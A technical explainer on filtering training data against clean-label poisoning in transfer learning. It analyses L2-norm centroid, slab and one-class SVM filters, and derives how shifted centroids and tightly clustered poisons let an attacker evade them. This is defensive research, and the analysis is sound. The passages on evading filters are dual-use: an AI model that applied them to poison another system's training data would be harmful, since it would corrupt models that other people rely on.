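# Outlier and one-class SVM filtering against data poisoning, and why it misses attacks on transfer learning

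## Poisoned training data, transfer learning and filtering before training

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves in a way the attacker wants. One family of defences cleans the data before training by scoring how unusual each example is for its class and discarding the most unusual ones. The L2-norm filter, for instance, removes the points farthest from the average of their class. The one-class SVM (support vector machine) filter learns a region that holds most of a class and removes the points outside it.

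Neither filter has reliably removed poisons aimed at transfer learning, the practice of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports the main published comparison. The one-class SVM filter removed about a fifth of the poisons in each of two attacks. The L2-norm filter removed half in one attack and nearly all in the other, where it also removed 9% of the clean images.

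### What an attacker wants from a poison

A poison is a training example that an attacker has altered or added to change what the trained model does. The attacker usually doesn't need to break into a system to plant one. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer who wants an organization's spam filter to block a competitor's mail, and who can add to the filter's training set by emailing people in the organization. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset gathered from the web, by buying expired domains that the dataset still indexed.

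The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their purpose. Availability poisoning makes a model useless by lowering its accuracy on all inputs. In an early example, attackers padded spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages too. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data. A defender can usually notice this damage by measuring the model's accuracy.

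Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen test input, or a handful, and leaves its other predictions alone. The chosen input, called the target, is not in the training set. The attack is hard to detect from overall accuracy, which fell by only 0.2% on average in the transfer-learning experiments of Shafahi and colleagues. Backdoor poisoning, another type in the NIST scheme, teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch, which the attacker must then place in the input at test time. A targeted attack doesn't require the attacker to alter the input at test time.

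In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. The photograph is the target, and "frog" is its true class. "Ship" is the poison class, since the poisons are pictures of ships labelled as ships. The papers use conflicting names for these classes. Zhu and colleagues call ship the "target class", while Peri and colleagues, who reuse the same frogs and ships, call frog the "target class" and ship the "base class".

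### Clean labels

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the frog photograph itself to the training set with the label "ship". A model that fits its training data would then repeat the error at test time, but anyone who looked through the data would find a frog labeled as a ship.

A clean-label poison avoids this. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a real photograph of a ship, keeping each change within a limit called the perturbation budget. Shafahi and colleagues report that their attack still worked with a limit of only 2 on a brightness scale of 255. The attacker then leaves the picture where a data collector will pick it up, and a human labeller sees a ship and labels it "ship".

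That label is correct and is the one the attack requires, so human labelling cannot remove such a poison, however careful the labellers are or however many check it. A reviewer would have to spot the alteration in the pixels, which is hard. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks. According to Han and colleagues, the annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that change an image's features and keep its label, which is close to chance.

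### Feature space and the two kinds of transfer learning

In a neural network that classifies images, all the layers but the last form the feature extractor, φ, which turns the pixels of an image x into a vector, a list of numbers written φ(x). The last layer uses this vector to classify the image. In InceptionV3, a network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the vector has 2,048 numbers, so each image corresponds to a point in a 2,048-dimensional feature space. After training, images of the same class tend to lie near each other in this space.

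Two images can have nearly identical pixels but very different features. Because φ is a complicated nonlinear function, someone who knows it can search for a tiny change in pixels that moves φ(x) a long way. An image can therefore still look like a ship while its features move towards those of a frog, and clean-label attacks on transfer learning depend on this.

The last layer is a linear classifier. For each class i, it holds a weight vector wᵢ and a number bᵢ, computes the score wᵢ · φ(x) + bᵢ, and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the prediction depends on which side of the decision boundary, the flat surface w · φ(x) + b = 0, the point φ(x) falls. Training shifts and rotates this boundary until the training points lie on the correct sides. A targeted attack succeeds when fitting the poisons moves the boundary so that the target falls on the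 wrong side.

Transfer learning reuses a feature extractor φ already trained on a large dataset. In linear transfer learning, the developer freezes φ and trains only the weights and offsets of a linear classifier on the new data. Zhu and colleagues note that this is common in industry when there are too few labelled examples to train a good extractor from scratch. In end-to-end transfer learning, the developer keeps training φ along with the classifier.

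While φ stays frozen, every training image keeps its place in feature space and only the boundary moves, so the attacker can work out in advance where a poison will sit. If φ is trained too, the poison and the target may drift apart during training. When Zhu and colleagues crafted poisons using only the last layer's features, almost none of the attacks worked after end-to-end training. They had to apply the method to several layers at once to make it work again.

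The word "transfer" has a second meaning in this literature. A poison "transfers" if it also works on a model the attacker has not seen. Different feature extractors produce different feature spaces, so a poison close to the target in one may be far from it in another. Zhu and colleagues therefore crafted their poisons against a collection of substitute models and tested them on others. They call the setting gray-box if the victim's architecture was among the substitutes (with different trained weights) and black-box if it was not. Their title refers to this second meaning, though most of their experiments also involve transfer learning.

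### Why each example counts in a small fine-tuning set

Developers use transfer learning when labelled data are scarce, and each example in a small dataset has more influence on the model. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 images, 50 from each of ten classes, and five of the ship images were poisoned. Those five made up 1% of the dataset and 10% of the ship class, but would have made up only about 0.01% of the 48,000 images used for pretraining.

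There is also an algebraic reason why training can fit a single poison among many clean examples. In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained a last layer with 2,048 weights on 1,801 examples: 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poison. Each example sets one condition on the weights. Because there are more weights than conditions and no two images are identical, some choice of weights satisfies every condition exactly, so training can fit the poison along with all the clean examples.

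How far this carries over to other fine-tuning jobs depends on how closely the developer fits the data. Zhu and colleagues assume a "rational" victim who trains until the model fits the whole fine-tuning set, reasoning that accuracy on new data often keeps rising after the training error levels off. They chose the victim's training settings to ensure that fit. If a developer stopped earlier, the model might not fit some of the poisons.

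Scarcity is awkward for the defender as well. Discarding a tenth of a class of 50 leaves 45 images to learn from.

### Filtering before training

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes dataset sanitization as a dominant defence before training. Koh and colleagues formalized the general method, and Peri and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

1. Run every training example x through the pretrained feature extractor to obtain φ(x).
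2. Take the examples class by class, compute what is typical of each class (for the L2-norm filter, the average of its feature vectors), and give each example a score for how far it departs from that.
3. Discard the highest-scoring examples in each class. The removal fraction, the share of each class that the filter is set to discard, fixes how many go; 5% would be an ordinary choice.
4. Train the model on what remains.

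The defender estimates what is typical from data that already contain the poisons, so the attacker has a small influence on that estimate. The filter compares each example only with others that have the same label, so it compares a poisoned image labeled "ship" with other ships, not with frogs. Because the defender chooses the removal fraction beforehand, a dataset with no poisons loses about as many examples as a poisoned one. In end-to-end transfer learning, the scores describe the feature space before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning then changes that space.

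The letter ε stands for the removal fraction in Peri and colleagues, the share of poisons in the data in Koh and colleagues, and the perturbation budget in Zhu and colleagues.

The idea of sanitizing training data comes from network security. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues split about 500 hours of network traffic into slices of a few hours, trained a small anomaly detector on each slice, and had the detectors vote on which packets to remove before training the final one. They reasoned that each attack lasts only a short time and so affects only a few of the detectors, but warned that this fails when attacks are persistent or targeted.

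### The assumption behind the filters

This kind of filtering assumes that attackers have to use data that differ from the clean data. As Koh and colleagues describe the reasoning, poisoned data that resemble the clean data will not change the learned model much, so a defender who discards the points that look too different is protected. NIST states this more cautiously, saying that poisoned samples are "typically different" from regular ones.

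Outlier filtering is a reasonable defence against attacks that lower overall accuracy. The poisoned points, a few per cent of the data, have to outweigh the rest across the whole range of inputs, and a point far from its class shifts a linear boundary more than one in the middle of it. Even so, Koh and colleagues found ways to evade such filters. For example, some detectors flag points that have no near neighbours, and an attacker can get past them by placing several poisoned points close together.

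A targeted attack has to change the prediction at only one place in feature space, and the argument above does not show that a point must be an outlier to do that. Filtering is still worth trying because, as Peri and colleagues observe, the features of clean-label poisons often lie near the target's true class. For example, an image that human labellers take for a ship may sit among the frogs in feature space. Whether a filter removes it depends on how far it lies from the other ships relative to how widely they are scattered.

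### Measuring whether a filter works

Three measures recur in the tests. Poison recall is the share of poisons that a filter removes. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the target receives the attacker's label. The defence success rate, which Peri and colleagues use, is the share of attacks that fail once the filter is in use, counting only attacks that succeed against an undefended model. An undefended model therefore scores 0%.

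Suppose an attacker tries 20 targets, with five poisons for each, and 10 of the attacks succeed. The attack success rate is 50%. The defender then filters the fine-tuning sets from those 10 successful attacks. The sets contain 50 poisons in total, and the filter removes 20 of them, so the poison recall is 40%. After retraining, the model no longer assigns the attacker's label to 6 of the 10 targets, so the defence success rate is 60%.

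Removing only some of the poisons can stop an attack, because the attack may need most of them to work. In one test, Han and colleagues removed only about half of the poisons, and the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. But where a single poison is enough, as in the dog and fish experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, a filter that removes nine poisons out of ten can leave the target misclassified if the remaining poison is as strong as the one in that experiment.

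These figures don't include the clean data that a filter discards, so the papers usually report that loss and the model's test accuracy beside them. In another test by Han and colleagues, two defences both held the attack success rate to 5%, but one discarded about 900 of the 50,000 training images and the other about 20,000.

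## How the L2-norm filter works and what it guarantees

The L2-norm filter measures distance with the L2 norm. The L2 norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a class with n training examples x₁, …, xₙ, the filter has three steps.

1. Average the feature vectors to obtain the class centroid: c = (1/n) · (φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).
2. Score each example by its distance from the centroid: s(xⱼ) = ‖φ(xⱼ) − c‖.
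3. Remove the ⌊εn⌋ examples with the highest scores, where ε is the removal fraction and the brackets mean rounding down.

With ten classes of 50 images and a removal fraction of 10%, the filter discards five images from each class, or 50 out of 500. Peri and colleagues set the fraction to 1% in one of their two tests, which used a larger training set. At that setting, the filter would remove nothing from a class of 50, because half an image rounds down to zero.

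The surviving examples of a class all lie inside a ball around its centroid, so *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls the method the sphere defence. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) calls it the "L2-distance-to-centroid" defence and uses "L2-norm defense" for a different and much weaker filter, which accepts any point within a fixed distance of the origin, whatever its class.

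The L2 ball limits how much any one poisoned point can change the model. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a single point can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily. Koh and colleagues call the limit on distance essential for this reason.

### The slab variant

The L2-norm filter treats all directions in feature space alike, although some matter much more than others for telling two classes apart. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centroids. For an example of class y, with z as the other class, the score is

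s(x) = |(φ(x) − c_y) · (c_y − c_z)|.

The dot product is the example's displacement along the line through the centroids, multiplied by the distance between the centroids. That distance is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The filter is called a slab because the surviving examples lie between two parallel planes.

Suppose feature space has two dimensions, with the ship centroid at (0, 0) and the frog centroid at (10, 0). A ship at (0, 6) is 6 units from its centroid but hasn't moved along the line between the centroids. A ship at (4, 0) is only 4 units away but has moved 40% of the way to the frog centroid. The L2-norm filter would discard the first ship before the second, and the slab filter would do the reverse.

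A defender can keep only the examples that pass both filters. Koh and colleagues measured what the slab adds on Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish photographs. With 1% poison, an attack that had to evade both filters raised the test error from 1% to 5%. An attack that could ignore the slab raised it to 8%.

The slab looks well suited to clean-label poisons, since a ship whose features resemble a frog's has probably moved far along the line between the two classes' centroids. But Peri and colleagues reported results only for the distance to the centroid. The slab is also harder to apply with more than two classes. In a ten-class problem, nine such lines connect each centroid to the others, and the defender doesn't know which one leads to the target's true class.

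### What the defender has to choose

The fraction of data removed varies widely between papers. Koh and colleagues removed 5% of each class, while Steinhardt and colleagues set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter would discard about 30% of it.

The fraction also caps the number of poisons the filter can remove. If ten of the 50 images in a class are poisons and the filter removes 10% of the class, at least five poisons remain, however well the score ranks them. To remove all ten, the filter would have to discard at least 20% of the class. The defender doesn't know which class contains the poisons, so they would have to remove 20% of all ten classes. That would discard 100 images, at least 90 of them clean.

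The second choice is the feature extractor. A clean-label poison would barely change distances between raw pixels, so the defender measures distances in feature space. But an attacker who knows the extractor can compute the same scores as the defender and check whether a poison would pass the filter. The scale of the features also matters, because features that vary widely contribute more to the distance.

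The defender must also decide which data to compute the centroids from. If some examples are known to be clean, the defender can use those. Otherwise, the centroids must be computed from the suspect data, including any poisoned examples. Steinhardt and colleagues studied both cases and found that whether the filter works at all can depend on this choice.

### The 2017 certificates

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a cleverer attack that would succeed, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on the damage any attack could do while passing the filter. In their setting, the attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's whole procedure, and adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction α of the clean ones. The defender applies both the sphere and slab filters, then trains a linear classifier on what remains.

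The classifier is an ordinary two-class support vector machine, not the one-class version used for filtering. Training minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w · x)), where x is the feature vector, w is the weight vector and the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero for a point well on the correct side of the boundary and grows linearly as the point approaches the boundary and crosses it.

The argument for the bound runs as follows. Take any weights w. The most damaging thing an attacker can do to this fixed classifier is to place every poison at the accepted point where its loss is highest. The total training loss, divided by the number of clean examples, is then at most

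U(w) = (average loss on the clean data) + α · (highest loss at any accepted point).

The defender's training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss is at most U(w) for every w. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone is also at most U(w). A single w with a small U(w) therefore certifies the defence against every attack of that size. The filter makes this possible by keeping the second term of U(w) finite.

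The algorithm finds such a w by repeatedly picking the accepted point with the highest loss under the current weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at that point. Together, the points it picks form a real attack, which shows how close the bound is to the damage an attacker can achieve.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centroids, which no poison can move. They tested two image datasets:

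- MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens.
- Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs, represented by their InceptionV3 features.

With poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, none of the tested attacks raised the test error above 4% on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish. The certified limits, which also cover untested attacks, were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. A limit on the average hinge loss also limits the error rate, because every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1.

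The same defence did much worse on text, so its protection depends heavily on the dataset. IMDB is a set of 25,000 film reviews represented by counts of 89,527 distinct words. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the region that the filters accept without moving the two classes farther apart.

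### What the certificates leave out

The certificates limit the average error, and Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly exclude targeted attacks. The Dogfish test set has 600 images, so an error rate of 10% allows 60 mistakes, and a targeted attacker needs one. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison in their dog and fish experiment, which used the same number of clean training images and the same feature extractor as Dogfish. Their experiment had no filter, so it doesn't show that the poison would have survived one, but even a valid certificate for average error would not have ruled out the attack.

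The bounds also rest on assumptions that may not hold in transfer learning. One is that the model's loss on the clean training data is close to its loss on new data. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this by restricting the size of the weights. The possible gap between the two losses shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so, other things being equal, it would be about five times as wide for a fine-tuning set of 500 images as for MNIST-1-7. A developer who trains until the model fits every example, as Zhu and colleagues assume, may not restrict the weights enough.

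Another assumption is that discarding clean outliers hardly changes the model. This is more plausible for thousands of images than for a class of 50.

The loss must also be convex, which means roughly that training can't get stuck in a false minimum. This holds for a linear classifier on frozen features but not for end-to-end transfer learning. Finally, the calculation needs a clean dataset, which a defender whose data may be poisoned doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues present the calculation as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

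### When the centroids come from poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues then had the defender estimate the centroids from the combined clean and poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, they could still certify both image datasets. With 30% poison, their attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

The attack placed almost all the poisons at a single location, which pulled the estimated centroid of their class towards them. This rotated the line between the two centroids, and the slab with it. The poisons could then sit far beyond the centroid of the opposite class and still pass the slab filter. The sphere filter alone could not stop them.

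Small amounts of poison have much less effect on the centroids. Koh and colleagues compared an attack that used fixed centroids, calculated from the clean data, with one that recalculated them as the poisons moved. With 3% poison in a spam dataset, the recalculating attack raised the test error only a few percentage points more than the fixed one. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the fixed attack added 1.1 points to the error and the recalculating attack added 7.5. They concluded that the direction of the slab is easier to disturb than the ball.

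Researchers knew of this weakness in centroid-based detectors before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) considers a detector that updates its centroid as new data arrive. The attacker wants it to accept a point A outside the ball. The natural strategy is to insert points where the line from the centroid to A meets the edge of the ball. The detector accepts each one and shifts its centroid slightly towards A, until A falls inside the ball.

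### How far a few poisons move the centroid

Peri and colleagues warn that the centroid is prone to poisoning when classes are small, as do Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) in *Bullseye Polytope*. The following calculation of the size of the effect is original to this report.

Suppose that a class contains n images whose features scatter around a centroid c. The attacker alters m of them, and each alteration displaces the features by the same vector Δ. The sum of the feature vectors changes by mΔ, so their average changes by (m/n)Δ, and the new centroid is

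c′ = c + (m/n)Δ.

The poisons now scatter around c + Δ, at a distance of (1 − m/n)‖Δ‖ from the new centroid. The clean images still scatter around c, at a distance of (m/n)‖Δ‖ on the opposite side. Each additional poison therefore moves the centroid closer to the poisons and farther from the clean images.

These distances count only the direction of Δ. The filter's score also includes the natural scatter of the images in every direction. If S² is the average squared distance of the images from the centre of their own group, and is the same for both groups, the average squared scores are

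- poisons: S² + (1 − m/n)²‖Δ‖²
- clean images: S² + (m/n)²‖Δ‖²

The difference between them is (1 − 2m/n)‖Δ‖². With a centroid from trusted data, it would be the full ‖Δ‖². For a class of 50, the figures are:

| Poisons in the class | Shift of the centroid | Distance to the poisons' centre | Distance to the clean images' centre | Difference in average squared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1‖Δ‖ | 0.9‖Δ‖ | 0.1‖Δ‖ | 0.8‖Δ‖² |
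| 10 | 0.2‖Δ‖ | 0.8‖Δ‖ | 0.2‖Δ‖ | 0.6‖Δ‖² |
| 25 | 0.5‖Δ‖ | 0.5‖Δ‖ | 0.5‖Δ‖ | 0 |

With five poisons, the difference in score between poisons and clean images is still four-fifths of what it would be with a trusted centroid. If the filter misses the poisons, the shift of the centroid is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. More likely, the scores of clean images vary too much for this difference to be detectable, a problem that depends on how distance behaves in many dimensions.

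With 25 poisons, the centroid lies halfway between the two groups, and the score no longer separates them. This fits the tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, in which the filter failed almost completely against 25 poisons. Beyond 25, the clean images have higher scores on average, so the filter tends to discard them first.

The result depends on the attacker replacing clean images. An attacker who adds 25 poisons to 50 clean images controls only a third of the class, so a third of the difference remains. If the poisons move in different directions, the centroid shifts by m/n times their average displacement, and their spread around that average raises their scores a little.

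The formula also helps explain why 30% poison did so much more harm than 3% in the earlier experiments. If the attacker puts all the poisons into one of two equal classes, 3% poison makes up about 6% of that class and reduces the difference in squared score to 0.89‖Δ‖², while 30% poison makes up 37.5% of the class and reduces the difference to 0.25‖Δ‖².

### Filters built on a clean initial set

A defender can prevent this shift by computing the centroids from data the attacker cannot alter. Wang and colleagues studied such filters in online learning, where a model updates on one example at a time. The defender computes the centroids from a clean initial set and accepts or rejects each new example. The attacker knows the filter and inserts examples to steer a linear classifier towards weights the attacker has chosen.

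Each accepted example x with label y adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights, so the attacker can push the weights only in directions where the filter accepts examples. If the ball around either centroid is large enough to contain the origin, it includes points in every direction, so a simple attack reaches the chosen weights quickly. If the ball is small enough, and the clean examples of both classes push the weights away from the attacker's goal, the attacker can't reach it with any number of poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues proved similar conditions for the slab.

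They then tested the filters on four datasets. The slab filter was the strongest, and their theory still ruled out the attack at thresholds where this filter kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. In a second set of experiments, where attackers supplied 10% of the incoming data, the error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning by discarding too much clean data, and looser ones let the poisoning proceed faster.

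The impossibility result covers an attacker who wants one particular set of weights. A targeted attacker has a much easier goal, because any weights that make the model misclassify the target will do. Wang and colleagues leave targeted and clean-label attacks to future work.

A trusted set also has to be large enough to locate the centroid. The average of k randomly chosen clean images is typically about S/√k from the true centroid, where S is the typical distance of an image from that centroid. With ten verified ships, the error is about 0.32S. Five poisons in a class of 50 would each have to move by more than 3S to shift the centroid that far. However, they would shift it in a direction that suits the attacker, whereas the direction of the sampling error is random.

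## How the one-class SVM filter works

The L2-norm filter accepts points within a set distance of the class centroid, which works poorly for classes that are not clustered around their centroid. If half the ship photographs show tankers at sea and half show yachts in harbour, their features may form two groups with the centroid in the empty space between them. A one-class support vector machine instead learns a region whose shape follows the data.

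Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) introduced the one-class SVM in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They wanted to use unlabelled examples to learn a function that is positive on a region containing most of a distribution and negative elsewhere. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes, but theirs has only one, so it separates the data from the origin.

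### The optimization problem

Write uⱼ = φ(xⱼ) for the feature vector of example j. The method maps each feature vector into a further space by a function ψ, which nobody has to compute. The method needs only the dot products ψ(u) · ψ(v), and a formula called the kernel, k(u, v), supplies them. Peri and colleagues used the radial basis kernel in their poison filter:

k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²).

The kernel measures how similar two vectors are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Each ψ(u) therefore has length 1, and the dot product of any two is positive, so a plane can always separate the mapped examples from the origin.

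For a class of n examples, training finds the plane w · ψ(u) = ρ that solves

minimize ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) · (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ) − ρ

subject to w · ψ(uⱼ) ≥ ρ − ξⱼ and ξⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

The distance from the origin to the plane is ρ/‖w‖. The first and last terms of the objective push the plane away from the origin, which shrinks the region on its far side. The slack ξⱼ measures how far example j falls short of the plane, and the middle term penalizes this shortfall. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. A small ν means a large penalty for leaving any example outside the region.

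At the solution, w is a weighted sum of the mapped examples, so the score of a vector u is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples:

score(u) = α₁k(u₁, u) + … + αₙk(uₙ, u).

The machine accepts u if its score is at least ρ. Typical points get high scores, whereas the L2-norm filter gives them low ones. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). Within those limits, the solver minimizes the sum of αᵢαⱼk(uᵢ, uⱼ) over all pairs, which puts the weight on the examples that least resemble the others. Examples well inside the region get zero weight, and those with nonzero weight are the support vectors.

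### The ν-property

The method's best-known guarantee is that at most a fraction ν of the training examples can end up outside the region. At the solution, every example strictly outside has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn examples can have that weight. At least νn examples must also be support vectors, because fewer could not bring the total to 1.

The documentation of scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM*, a widely used implementation, includes an example small enough to check by hand. The data are the five numbers 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, with γ = 1 and ν = 0.5. Here νn is 2.5, so at most two points can lie outside, and no weight can exceed 0.4. The scores that the library prints correspond to these weights, after rescaling so that the weights add up to 1:

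| Point | Weight | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.7119 | outside |
| 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.8219 | on the boundary |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.8222 | inside |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0.8225 | inside |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6933 | outside |

The two rejected points carry four-fifths of the total weight, so the points a defender would most like to ignore have the most influence on the region. The point at 0.44 lies exactly on the boundary because its score equals ρ. The library accepts it, but a rounding error could have caused it to be rejected.

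The ν-property limits the fraction of examples a one-class SVM discards to at most ν, so the SVM can discard fewer than νn examples, or none, whereas the L2-norm filter always discards ⌊εn⌋. With a suitable kernel and a continuous distribution, the fraction the SVM discards approaches ν as the dataset grows. A defender who wants to remove a fixed number of examples can rank them by score and discard the lowest.

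### The enclosing-sphere version

Tax and Duin arrived at a closely related method in 1999 by looking for the smallest ball that encloses most of the data, with a penalty for each point left out. Applied in the kernel's space, their ball has its centre at a = α₁ψ(u₁) + … + αₙψ(uₙ), and the squared distance of an example from that centre is

‖ψ(u) − a‖² = 1 + ‖a‖² − 2 · score(u).

A point is close to the centre exactly when its score is high. For the radial basis kernel, the two methods therefore accept the same region if their penalties match. The one-class SVM filter can be seen as a sphere filter in the kernel's space, with a centre that gives most of the weight to unusual examples.

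### Kernel width

How much the one-class SVM filter differs from the L2-norm filter depends on γ. A small γ gives a wide kernel, in which even distant points count as similar, and a large γ gives a narrow one. For two images 10 units apart in feature space, the similarity is 0.99 when γ is 0.0001, 0.37 when γ is 0.01, and effectively zero when γ is 1.

Take a very wide kernel first. When γ‖u − v‖² is small, exp(−γ‖u − v‖²) is close to 1 − γ‖u − v‖². Substituting this into the score gives

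score(u) ≈ constant − γ‖u − c_α‖², where c_α = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ.

The filter then ranks examples by their distance from a single centre, much as the L2-norm filter does. With ν = 1, every weight equals 1/n, so c_α is the ordinary centroid and the two rankings agree. With a small ν, only the outermost examples have weight, so c_α is the centre of a ball that just encloses nearly all the examples. One distant poison can move this centre much farther than it would move the class average.

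With a very narrow kernel, each example resembles only itself. The sum that the solver minimizes reduces to α₁² + … + αₙ², which is smallest when all the weights equal 1/n. Every example then has a score of 1/n, the same as the boundary, so the scores no longer distinguish a poison from a clean image. The accepted region shrinks to a small spot around each example.

A useful width lies somewhere in between, and scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* guide says that no exact formula exists for choosing it. By default, the library sets γ to 1/(d · V), where d is the number of features and V is the variance of all the entries in the data. The average of γ‖u − v‖² over pairs of examples is then at most about 2, so a typical similarity is around e⁻² = 0.14 or higher. Before version 0.22, the default was 1/d, which doesn't depend on how widely the features vary, so updating the library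 could change which images the same code discards.

### Fitting the filter on suspect data

To filter poisons, Peri and colleagues fitted a separate one-class SVM to each class, with ν = 0.01. They don't report the kernel width.

In this use, the defender fits the region to the same data the filter is meant to clean. The scikit-learn guide distinguishes novelty detection, which tests whether a new observation belongs with clean training data, from outlier detection, where the training data already contain the unwanted points. According to the guide, the one-class SVM was designed for novelty detection and "does not perform very well" at outlier detection, because it is sensitive to outliers in its training data. The weights in the five-point example show why it has this sensitivity.

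The guide adds that the method can still work for outlier detection if the user tunes ν carefully. A defender against poisoning has little to tune it on, because choosing ν by how well the filter catches poisons would require some known poisons, and a new attack might not resemble them.

*Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* tested one-class SVMs as network intrusion detectors after an attacker had slipped malicious samples into their training data, and found that accuracy fell to 0.5 in most settings. The attacks targeted the detector itself, which was the final product rather than a filter for another model, so the figure doesn't carry over to clean-label poisons. But it does show how badly the method can fail when an attacker supplies part of the data. The paper proposes cleaning the data first with a different algorithm.

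### Why poisons that lie close together are harder to remove

Each example's score is a weighted sum of similarities, so any nearby example with a non-zero weight raises the score. A poison that lies alone, far from the clean images of its class, gets a low score. Several poisons that lie far from the class but close to one another raise each other's scores.

The effect is easiest to see with ν = 1, when all the weights are equal and the score is the average similarity to the class. In an invented example, a class has 50 images, and the similarity is 0.1 between two clean images, 0.05 between a poison and a clean image, and 0.9 between two poisons.

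| Poisons in the class | Score of a clean image | Score of a poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 48 × 0.1 + 0.05) / 50 = 0.117 | (1 + 49 × 0.05) / 50 = 0.069 |
| 5 | (1 + 44 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.05) / 50 = 0.113 | (1 + 4 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.05) / 50 = 0.137 |

The single poison scores well below the clean images. When there are five poisons, each is just as far from the clean images as the single one was, but all five score as more typical of the class than the clean images. A filter that discarded the lowest scores would therefore remove clean images first.

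With a small ν, the solver chooses the weights, but a similar thing happens. Suppose, as a simplification, that the clean images in a class are all identical, that the m poisons are also identical, and that the similarity between the two groups is κ, which is less than 1. If the poisons have a total weight of β, the solver minimizes

β² + (1 − β)² + 2κβ(1 − β),

which is lowest at β = ½. At that point, both groups have the same score and both lie on the boundary, so the filter removes neither. The filter can exclude the poisons only if the limit on their weights keeps β below ½. Each can have a weight of at most 1/(νn), so the condition is m/(νn) < ½, or m < νn/2.

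A tight cluster therefore escapes once it contains half as many poisons as the number of examples ν lets the filter remove. For a class of 5,000 with ν = 0.01, 25 poisons are enough. Real clean images are far from identical. If they are more scattered than the poisons, the solver puts less weight on the poisons to balance the two groups, so an even smaller cluster escapes.

Raising ν helps the filter remove poisons, but it also lets the filter discard more clean data. In the simplified case, ν must be above 0.2 to remove five identical poisons from a class of 50. Using that setting on every class could discard about a fifth of the dataset.

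Other outlier detectors share this weakness. According to the scikit-learn guide, its outlier detectors assume that outliers lie in regions of low density and so "cannot form a dense cluster". How closely poisons cluster depends on the attack. A feature collision attack aims every poison at the target's point in feature space, so the poisons tend to end up near one another. The kernel width also matters. Poisons add almost nothing to each other's scores if the width is much smaller than the gaps between them, and if it is very large, they affect the ranking only by moving the centre.

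### What ν = 0.01 permits

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on classes of two very different sizes. In the test with the larger classes, each of CIFAR-10's ten classes had 5,000 training images, so ν = 0.01 allowed the filter to remove about 50 from each. The attacker had placed 50 poisons in one class, so the filter could remove them all only if every image it rejected in that class was a poison. The filter removed 1.0% of the clean images, which agrees with the ν-property.

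The other test used classes of 50 images, for which νn is only 0.5, so the filter should have removed nothing. This also follows from the weights, which add up to 1. An example outside the region must have a weight at the upper limit, which here is 1/0.5 = 2, so no example can be outside the region. The defender would have to set ν above 0.02 to remove even one image from a class of 50, and to at least 0.1 to remove five.

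Yet Peri and colleagues report that the filter removed 7.1% of the clean images in this test, or three to four per class, as well as some of the poisons. They don't comment on the discrepancy. The instructions released with the paper's code, *Deep KNN Defense Against Clean Label Poisoning Attacks*, cover only the paper's own nearest-neighbour defence and don't mention the one-class SVM, ν or the kernel width. The cause is therefore unknown, though there are several possible causes.

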